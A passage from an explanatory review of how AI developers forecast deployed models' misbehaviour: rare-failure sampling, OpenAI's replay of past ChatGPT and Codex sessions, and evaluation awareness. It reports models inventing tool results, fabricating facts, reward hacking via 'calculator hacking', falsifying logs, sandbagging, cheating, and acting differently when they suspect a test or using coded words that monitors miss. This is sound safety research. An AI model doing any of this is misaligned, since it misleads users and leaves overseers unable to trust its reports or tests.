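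All of these checks are also much smaller than real deployments. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests, and suggest that reaching billions of prompts requires only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, and a new kind of prompt could appear at any point. They also suggest measuring elicitation probabilities during deployment and updating the forecast, which would shorten the extrapolation and reveal some changes in what people ask.

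Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model until forecasts from small tests are accurate. In an artificial game where a language model must keep a password secret, this training reduced the average squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. It also reduced the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk. Such training can help a developer, but an outside tester has to forecast the behavior of whatever model the developer releases.

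### Sampling the rare answers

Extrapolation matters less if testers can measure small probabilities directly, but this is difficult. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a small number of ordinary samples gave only upper limits on the failure rates of a model and its fine-tuned version, which wasn't enough to tell whether fine-tuning had made failures rarer. The paper instead measures failures under conditions that make them common, then uses those measurements to estimate the rate under conditions where they are rare.

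Angell and colleagues do this for individual prompts with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations, draw k answers from that version, and estimate the original model's elicitation probability as

(1/k) · Σ h(y_i) · p(y_i)/q(y_i).

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p(y_i) and q(y_i) are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give to answer y_i. Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe model once in ten. If the unsafe model makes every harmful answer 1,000 times more likely, then 1,000 samples from it contain about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and the estimate is 100 × 0.001/1,000 = 0.0001. The same number of samples from the original model would probably contain no harmful answers.

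The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues then used them to forecast the worst-query risk on held-out prompts, with good results. But they had randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests between the test and the held-out set, so most held-out prompts were rewordings of requests already in the test.

Importance sampling works badly if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. It may swear constantly, for instance, but in sentences the original would almost never write. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, measure this problem. They ask how cheaply someone can build a sampler whose failures look like the model's own. If S is the set of answers that show the behaviour, the sampler should produce each answer y in S with probability

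p(y | S) = p(y)/p(S),

where p(S) is the total probability of the behaviour. One can always sample from the original model and keep only the answers in S, but this takes an average of 1/p(S) attempts per answer, or 100,000 when p(S) is 0.00001.

To have a reference for comparison, Xun and colleagues drew 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, or one billion in total. A program labelled the answers for seven easily recognised behaviours, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or using a Chinese character. From these they made 21 tasks, with p(S) between about 0.00001 and 0.1. At least 10% of a sampler's answers must show the behaviour. Its score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its failures and the model's own, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. They compute it in both directions, because a sampler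 can miss failures that the model produces or generate ones that the model almost never would.

No method was accurate while using little compute. Writing special system prompts or adding a vector to the activations took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. Fine-tuning the model on its own genuine failures gave results that kept improving and caught up with those methods after about a million runs, most of which were needed to find the failures. None of the more elaborate training methods clearly beat this fine-tuning.

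In one task, the model had to explain an idiom, and it swore in about one answer in 18,000. The best method for choosing system prompts produced swearing answers with a divergence of about 25, so a typical one was tens of billions of times more likely under that method than among the model's own swearing answers. Fine-tuning reduced the divergence to about 4, or a factor of roughly 70 in likelihood, but took 3.7 million runs. Adding a vector to the activations gave a divergence of 47 and produced mostly gibberish.

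Samplers with lower divergence also gave better estimates of p(S), so these scores matter for forecasting. The methods that use little compute also had high divergence on two models with about 30 billion parameters. All the methods did worse on longer answers and on behaviours that only another language model could judge, such as claiming to have a body. These cases are closer to the failures developers worry about.

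Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, and PosteriorBench's scores require the probabilities of whole answers, so neither is much use to someone with only black-box access. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only prompts and answers, along with a graded measure of severity, such as answer length when the concern is a model that fails to stop writing. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, generates similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the worst 10%, and 30% of the final prompts exceed the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%.

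They estimated the probability of excessively long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 queries. But they randomly assembled the prompts from another model's tokens, and changing that model changes the estimate. The method can compare two models on the same artificial prompts, but it doesn't estimate how often real users would see the failure. Replaying real conversations would give more realistic prompts, but Eshra and colleagues note that direct counts from such replays become imprecise when failures are very rare.

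## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

A forecast from test prompts can fail because people ask different things in real use. A company with a popular chatbot can reduce this problem by having its next model answer messages from real conversations with the current one before release. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on the company's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method predicted the direction of most large changes in misbehaviour, but its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

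### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and GPT-5.4 is ready for testing. The researchers pick user messages at random from GPT-5.2's conversations. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have GPT-5.4 write a new reply. An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.

For each kind of misbehaviour they want to track, the researchers write instructions for a grader, a language model that decides whether a reply shows it. They don't change these instructions afterwards. If the grader flags 25 of 100,000 replies as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. After release, the same grader labels a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies, and the researchers compare the rate it finds with the forecast.

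If the grader changed between the replay and the grading after release, it would be unclear whether the model or the grader had caused a difference in the results. But an unchanged grader may make the same mistakes both times, so a good match means only that the replay predicted what the grader would flag.

The method simulates a single reply. In real use, a different reply may change what the user writes next, and so the rest of the conversation. In preliminary experiments, however, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

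Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers removed identifying information automatically. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, so the forecasts don't cover these uses.

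The graders tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing tool results.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The main results use the April forecasts. This procedure is close to the prediction evaluations that Chan proposed, except that OpenAI both makes and scores the forecasts.

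### Which way a rate will move

OpenAI's usual tests include "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. They cover nine of the 20 categories, so three releases give 27 cases in which to predict whether a rate will rise or fall. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

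Replay did better than the challenging prompts, but its lead is smaller than it looks from the headline figures. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors were on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times. A developer also can't know in advance which changes will be large. Across all 27 cases, whatever the size of the change, replay was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

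Testing a new model on prompts that earlier models failed can wrongly predict whether unsafe answers will become more or less common in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to challenging prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real use the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. This can happen when a model handles ordinary cases better, even if it handles hard ones worse, because ordinary cases are far more common.

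### How often the misbehaviour will occur

The forecasts of rates were often close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

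A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others and a forecaster only needs to know roughly how common each kind is. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in about 322 of every 100,000 replies and gave unsafe answers about self-harm in about four. The rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates unchanged.

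The researchers compared these two forecasts with a score that penalises a forecaster for being surprised. If q is the share of real replies that show the misbehaviour and f is the forecast, the average penalty per reply is

L(f) = −q ln f − (1 − q) ln(1 − f).

It is lowest when f equals q. If b is the previous model's rate and all the rates are small, the difference between the two penalties is approximately

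L(f) − L(b) ≈ q ln(b/f) + f − b.

A negative difference favours replay. For inventing tool results, replay forecast a rate of 198.2 per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.2's rate was 65.0 and GPT-5.4's real rate was 206.8, so the difference is 206.8 × ln(65.0/198.2) + 198.2 − 65.0, or about −97 per 100,000 replies. Replay correctly predicted that this misbehaviour would become about three times as common. The table shows this and some other categories, with all rates per 100,000 replies.

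| Misbehaviour | Replay forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's real rate | Difference in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | +99.6 |

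Replay had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The researchers reversed the signs of the 20 differences in penalty in every possible combination. In 66% of the combinations, the average favoured replay at least as much as the real average did (p = 0.66). The forecasts registered before release gave almost the same result (p = 0.64).

Replay's forecast was closer than the previous model's rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. It was closer in only three of the other nine, where assuming no change was already fairly accurate. Replay can be useful even without a better average score, because assuming no change can never predict one. It can also give false reassurance, as when it forecast that fabricated facts would become half as common and they became more common.

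Replay did somewhat better against forecasts of rates from the challenging prompts, with a lower penalty in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers made these forecasts by fitting a line for each category to just three earlier models. They found and corrected an error in the forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmatory. With the uncorrected forecasts from before release, replay had a lower penalty in seven categories, but its overall advantage could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

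### Calculator hacking

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the developers wanted.

When the researchers replayed GPT-5's conversations with GPT-5.1, the automated audit detected calculator hacking. The old conversations elicited the behaviour even though it was new with GPT-5.1. Had OpenAI run the audit at the time, it would have known about the problem before releasing the model. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and it is the only new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers know of in ChatGPT over the whole period, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would catch something rarer or better hidden.

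Replay badly underestimated its rate in GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would also have given too low a number, but only by a factor of 3.2. Replay also got the direction of change wrong, predicting that the habit would nearly disappear when it became three times as common.

### Where the errors came from

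An error can arise because people ask GPT-5.4 different things from what they asked GPT-5.2. It can also arise because the simulation differs from the real service, for instance in how a tool responds. To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. The full error is then a product:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate when replaying GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate when replaying GPT-5.4's conversations / forecast).

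The first ratio compares the same model on the same kind of conversation, so it measures the mismatch between the simulation and the real service. The second ratio keeps the model and the simulation fixed, so it measures the effect of changed conversations. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The largest errors came mostly from the mismatch between the simulation and the real service. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, no GPT-5.4 forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Changes in the conversations therefore explain at most a factor of about 2.5 of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, and the mismatch must explain the rest, a factor of at least about eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT uses, which they say they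 have since corrected. Such a difference is likely to disrupt a habit that depends on the browser tool.

Changes in the conversations mattered less, perhaps because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same product and people used them in similar ways. The researchers warn that this may not hold when a release gives a model important new abilities or tools. They also found that in a typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but it is still a reason to use the most recent conversations available.

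### Whether a replay looks like a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which would make the forecast unreliable. To measure how recognisable replays are, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or a test. For six ordinary kinds of test, including coding problems, maths competition questions and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, it classed 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It classed only 5.12% of replays as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

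GPT-5.2 seemed to rely mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

Replays and real conversations were bound to get similar scores, because they share everything except the last reply. The score also measures how a finished transcript looks to a fresh copy of the model, which may differ from the model's reasoning as it replied. The researchers therefore searched the text GPT-5.2 wrote while working out its replies. This reasoning text mentioned a possible alignment test in 0.007% of replays and 0.018% of real conversations, but in 26.8% of the scenarios designed to reveal scheming. This is better evidence that replays avoid the problem, as long as a model's reasoning text mentions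 a test when the model recognises one.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replay is harder when a model acts on other systems. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one job, and each result depends on files and servers that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would be dangerous, because it might delete data or leak secrets during the test.

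Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could look at the original session, so it could return the same result if the new agent made the same call as the old one. It also had a copy of the code from the time of the session, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. If a command needed nothing from outside, the simulator could run it on the copied code and return the real output.

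To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge two continuations of the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. When the simulator had none of the extra help, the judge was wrong 11.6% of the time. When it had all of the help, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the judge and the simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4, and a more capable judge might detect differences that GPT-5.4 misses.

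A session can look real and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so a more direct check is to replay a model's own sessions. When GPT-5.4 was run on replays of its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real ones, and OpenAI describes the differences as just about within the error bars. The check covered only sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. The researchers didn't test how well the method works for agents whose environments are harder to copy.

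### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers can't see private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. People contributed to it in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in real use.

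The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. The forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons. This is clearly better than chance, but a developer with private data can forecast more accurately.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning text either, and the graders need it to identify some kinds of deception. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning shows that the model knew the claim was unsupported. Without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.115), and the loss of accuracy probably varies widely between kinds of misbehaviour.

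WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others, because its users were talking to ChatGPT. It also contains little that resembles a modern agent's work. An outsider who uses it still needs access to the new model before release, and can't check the forecast afterwards unless the developer publishes the real rates.

### Failures too rare to appear

If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a million replays is

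1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

So about nine times out of ten, the replay contains no such failures, even though a billion real conversations would contain about 100. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at one failure in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, 200,000 replays have only a 63% chance of containing at least one failure, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

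The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour needs several examples of a kind to detect it. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kinds. They assumed that the audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. On these assumptions, they could be 95% confident of detecting any new kind that occurs in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. A rarer kind could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

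The researchers suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the failure rates for the oversampling. One could also extrapolate from replies that came close to failing, as Jones and colleagues did with test prompts. But neither method helps if the failure occurs only with a kind of request that nobody made of the old model, such as one that only makes sense with a new tool.

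### Forecasts in published system cards

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety testing, with each major model. It first included replay forecasts in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), where it estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, a failure rate of 46.6 per 100,000. A reviewer in *GPT-5.4 is a substantial upgrade* found this table of near-perfect scores pointless. Percentages like these do make important changes hard to see, since doubling the failure rate would only lower 99.95% to 99.91%.

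The researchers later measured a harassment rate of 63.4, so the published forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.4. Their revised forecast of 36.5 was further off, and GPT-5.2's rate of 56.0 was closer than either forecast. The comparison is rough because it covers only one category and OpenAI had changed the simulation in the meantime.

For the next release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave forecasts based on GPT-5.4's conversations. OpenAI called the method experimental and said its estimates sometimes had significant biases. For example, the simulation showed GPT-5.5 fabricating facts more often, but OpenAI suspected that removing identifying information from the conversations had caused false alarms.

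OpenAI also replayed internal coding sessions with GPT-5.5. It graded misbehaviour by severity from 0 to 4, where level 3 covers actions a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4, though nearly always in minor ways. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases.

That result depends on whether the grader recognises unfamiliar kinds of serious misbehaviour. OpenAI tested this by removing the description of each known kind from the grader's instructions. The grader still put 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. Since staff mainly reviewed cases at levels 3 and 4, they could have missed many serious cases of a new kind.

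OpenAI changed its method of comparison in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It had both GPT-5.5 and the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, replay GPT-5.5's conversations, and reported the difference between the two simulations. This cancels out any bias that affects both models equally. In the GPT-5.4 test, for instance, the simulated harassment rate fell from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that 3% fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the simulated 36.5 was. Comparing simulations doesn't help when the simulation is wrong about only one of the models.

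For ChatGPT, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much harmful content overall as GPT-5.5. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise by 40%, to 0.07% of replies, and cases where the model falsely claims to have completed its work to fall by about 30%. It counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. With 20 categories, about two would pass that threshold by chance if nothing had changed.

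The simulation seems to have improved. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error compared with real use was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But this error measures only the mismatch between the simulation and the real service, because the model and the conversations were the same.

OpenAI couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much for them to be comparable with the measured rates. The forecast for harassment was about 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6. Yet OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop probably came from the new measurement. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, complained more generally that changes of method had made many of the card's figures impossible to compare with earlier ones. Williams and colleagues'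 rule of freezing the graders until after release is meant to prevent this problem.

In coding, replays of internal sessions suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported "increases of similar magnitude" when it monitored its staff's real use of the model, which is encouraging, but it gave no figures for the match. Some of the replayed sessions also came from an almost finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast didn't rest only on the old model's conversations.

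OpenAI had promised to prioritize checking its forecasts in future cards. The safety and alignment chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months later, do not compare its forecasts for GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT with the real rates, but they do include a new coding forecast. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each continued the same 54,218 internal tasks, and the grader flagged 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's at level 3 or above. If the flags are independent, the gap is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

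A likelier possibility is that Astra recognised the test. Its reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is evidence against Astra having behaved well only because it noticed the simulation. But in the same card OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so Astra may have suspected a test without mentioning it.

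## The same agents in safety tests and in real use

A safety test gives a useful forecast only if the agent would make the same kind of decision in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in tests and in real work for OpenAI and found that all six behaved worse in the tests. The usual worry is the reverse, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

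### Matching test decisions with real ones

Hsu and Arnesen studied long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. For example, an agent clearing disk space might find a note saying another team still needs the files. In the test, called "Respecting Warnings", the agent succeeds if it heeds the warning. The decisions from real use came from anonymised records of Codex.

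Hsu and Arnesen define the gap as the difference between a model's success in the test and its success in production decisions that "test a comparable distinction", though the tasks can differ. They describe the matching as approximate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), which gives the study's main figures.

Success was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real use, depending on the model. A developer who used the test results as forecasts would have underestimated every model's success. Adding the same correction to each forecast would have helped, but even the best correction, chosen with hindsight, would have left errors of up to 13.6 points.

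The test may still help to compare models. OpenAI adds in *How we measure alignment*, a statement of 3 December 2026, that models with better test scores tended to do better in production. This pattern comes from only six models, which is too few to rely on.

Flaws in the test, rather than the model recognising it as a test, might explain the gap. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes this as "evaluation-deployment mismatch", where a model believes a test is real use but acts differently in actual use because the test is a poor copy. For example, the warnings in OpenAI's test may have been harder to interpret than real ones, or heeding them may have made the task harder to finish.

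### What the agents thought the test was for

The agents' reasoning text suggests another explanation. Depending on the model, agents mentioned an evaluation in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts and 4.6% to 23.5% of attempts in real use. They often went on to guess what the test measured, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed wrong.

The agent succeeded in 22.8% of the attempts where it thought it was being tested on prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in text the agent will read. An agent that thinks this has a reason to ignore a warning, because an attacker might have planted it. The agent succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts where it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 46.1% of attempts overall.

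If g stands for what the agent thinks is going on, its success rate is

P(success) = Σ P(g) · P(success | g),

where the sum runs over all the possible guesses. Suppose an agent heeds a warning 60% of the time when it guesses the purpose of the test correctly, 20% when it suspects a prompt injection test, and 70% when it isn't thinking about tests. If these make up 50%, 30% and 20% of test attempts, it scores 50%. In real use the shares might be 5%, 5% and 90%, which gives 67%. The agent responds to each belief in the same way in both settings, but the test forecast is 17 points too low.

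A later model could also score higher without becoming more careful. If it guessed the purpose correctly in 80% of attempts and didn't think about tests in the other 20%, its score would rise from 50% to 62%. A developer who saw only the scores might conclude that training had made the model more careful.

Wrong guesses probably don't explain the whole gap in OpenAI's study. If every test attempt had succeeded as often as those where the model guessed correctly, the overall rate would have risen by 15.2 points. That increase is larger than the smallest gap but less than half the largest. The comparison is rough, because models that guessed wrong more often would presumably have gained more.

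### Telling the agents what the test measures

A clear warning is easier to heed, and it may also help agents guess correctly more often. The difference between 61.3% and 22.8% could therefore arise even if the guesses had no effect on behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen tested whether the guesses had an effect by changing what they told the agents.

Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its behaviour, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect. Stating the correct objective and stating an incorrect one shifted its behaviour in opposite directions. This is good evidence that a belief about the objective can change an agent's behaviour.

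This is weaker evidence that such beliefs caused the gap. Telling an agent that a test measures whether it respects warnings also tells it what to do, and the agent may give more weight to a statement in its instructions than to its own guess about what the test measures. Stating the objective could therefore change its behavior more than a guess would.

Recognising a test may still have an effect despite the first result. Most test attempts already mentioned an evaluation, so the announcement often gave the agent no new information. A more informative experiment would add the same announcement to copies of real tasks, where the agents rarely suspected a test. If the agents' success rate fell towards the rate in tests, recognition alone would explain part of the gap. If it didn't change, differences between the tasks or guesses about the objective would be more likely explanations.

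### When recognising a test improves behaviour

In other experiments, models behaved worse when they seemed less aware of being tested, which is the pattern developers usually worry about. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, some of which had grown stronger during training. They then suppressed a direction in the activations that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that the share of responses mentioning a test fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

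Judging by these figures, some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test, but most of it remained after the suppression. The dependence could be stronger than this, since some responses still mentioned a test, or weaker, since altering a model's activations can disrupt its behaviour in other ways. The natural control for such disruption is to suppress unrelated directions by the same amount.

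*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports the same pattern from work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Removing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, and inserting that awareness made it less common.

A single sentence can have a similar effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding a line saying the task was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts. The line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls the results tentative, but they suggest that developers can't assume a new model will react to a test as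 the last one did.

These results are compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. The added line mentions a benchmark but describes it as measuring behaviour, which suggests that cheating won't earn a good result. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates the two kinds of belief in Qwen3-32B, an open model. On a set of safety-test requests, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries. Awareness of a test can therefore change a forecast in either direction, depending on what the model thinks the tester wants.

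### Why the output record fits both readings

A clean test record may mean that a model is well behaved, or only that it behaves well when it recognises a test. Suppose one model never recognises tests and misbehaves 1% of the time everywhere. Another recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. The second model also misbehaves 1% of the time in testing (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10%). If it never mistakes real use for a test, it will misbehave ten times as often as the first after release. A larger test from the same source would measure the shared 1% more precisely but would not distinguish the two models.

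Reasoning text helps if the second model writes down its suspicions. But *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that monitoring outputs will miss any awareness a model acts on without stating. It surveyed open models in scenarios that tempt agents to misbehave, and most of the models almost never mentioned a test. They may not have recognised one, or they may have recognised it and not said so.

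An outsider can learn more by changing the prompt, as peralice did. It is easy to add the belief that a scenario is a test this way, but much harder to remove that belief once the model has formed it. Anthropic could try to remove it from Sonnet 4.5 because the company had white-box access to the model.

Correcting a forecast, though, requires knowing how this awareness affects behaviour as well as detecting it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2. For each transcript in an automated audit, an investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how strongly that activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The link was strong in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic reports little about whether the awareness made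 behaviour better or worse, or by how much, so a forecaster has reason to trust the audit less but can't tell how to adjust its results.

### Reasoning about the grader

In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use the word for a model's reasoning about rewards, grading or monitoring that lie outside the scenario's story. Schoen works at Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI.

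A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, in training or in real use. It can also be wrong about what earns a reward. In one example, a model recognises a safety test but concludes that it should follow every instruction, even though the tester wants it to refuse the dangerous ones. The agents that mistook a test of warnings for a test of prompt injection made a similar mistake.

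Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced metagaming through a stage of training that o3, an older OpenAI model, went through before any safety training. This stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, to improve capabilities. The share of responses that mentioned a test of alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% on safety tests. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming, the broader category, rose on both kinds of test. Metagaming also rose in a test where the model's reasoning hardly got longer, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

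The table compares the model at the end of this stage with the o3 that OpenAI released after further training, including alignment training.

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Falsifying a log to hide a breached limit | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on questions to avoid unwelcome consequences | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

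The apparent success in the log test could mean that the model learned to act well for the intended reasons, or that it learned to stop writing down its metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell these explanations apart.

Even when a model writes about being tested or judged, a monitor may miss it. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever was judging it. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find these terms, and a simple search for "test" or "evaluation" wouldn't have caught them.

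Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Automated flagging followed by manual review found it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. Hsu and Arnesen's agents mentioned an evaluation far more often, in 4.6% to 23.5% of real attempts. The studies used different samples and measures, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But part of the difference may be because Hsu and Arnesen looked only at moments when an agent had to make a safety decision, and a real warning can look like something a tester put there. If so, suspicion of a test affects real behaviour most in the situations that safety forecasts are about.

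A model's behaviour may also vary within real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model working in a setting where data retention is sensitive. The model might conclude that nobody is likely to log its actions. If it behaves well only because it expects monitoring, it may behave worse there, and a forecast based on monitored work would be too optimistic.

### Combining tests, monitoring and audits

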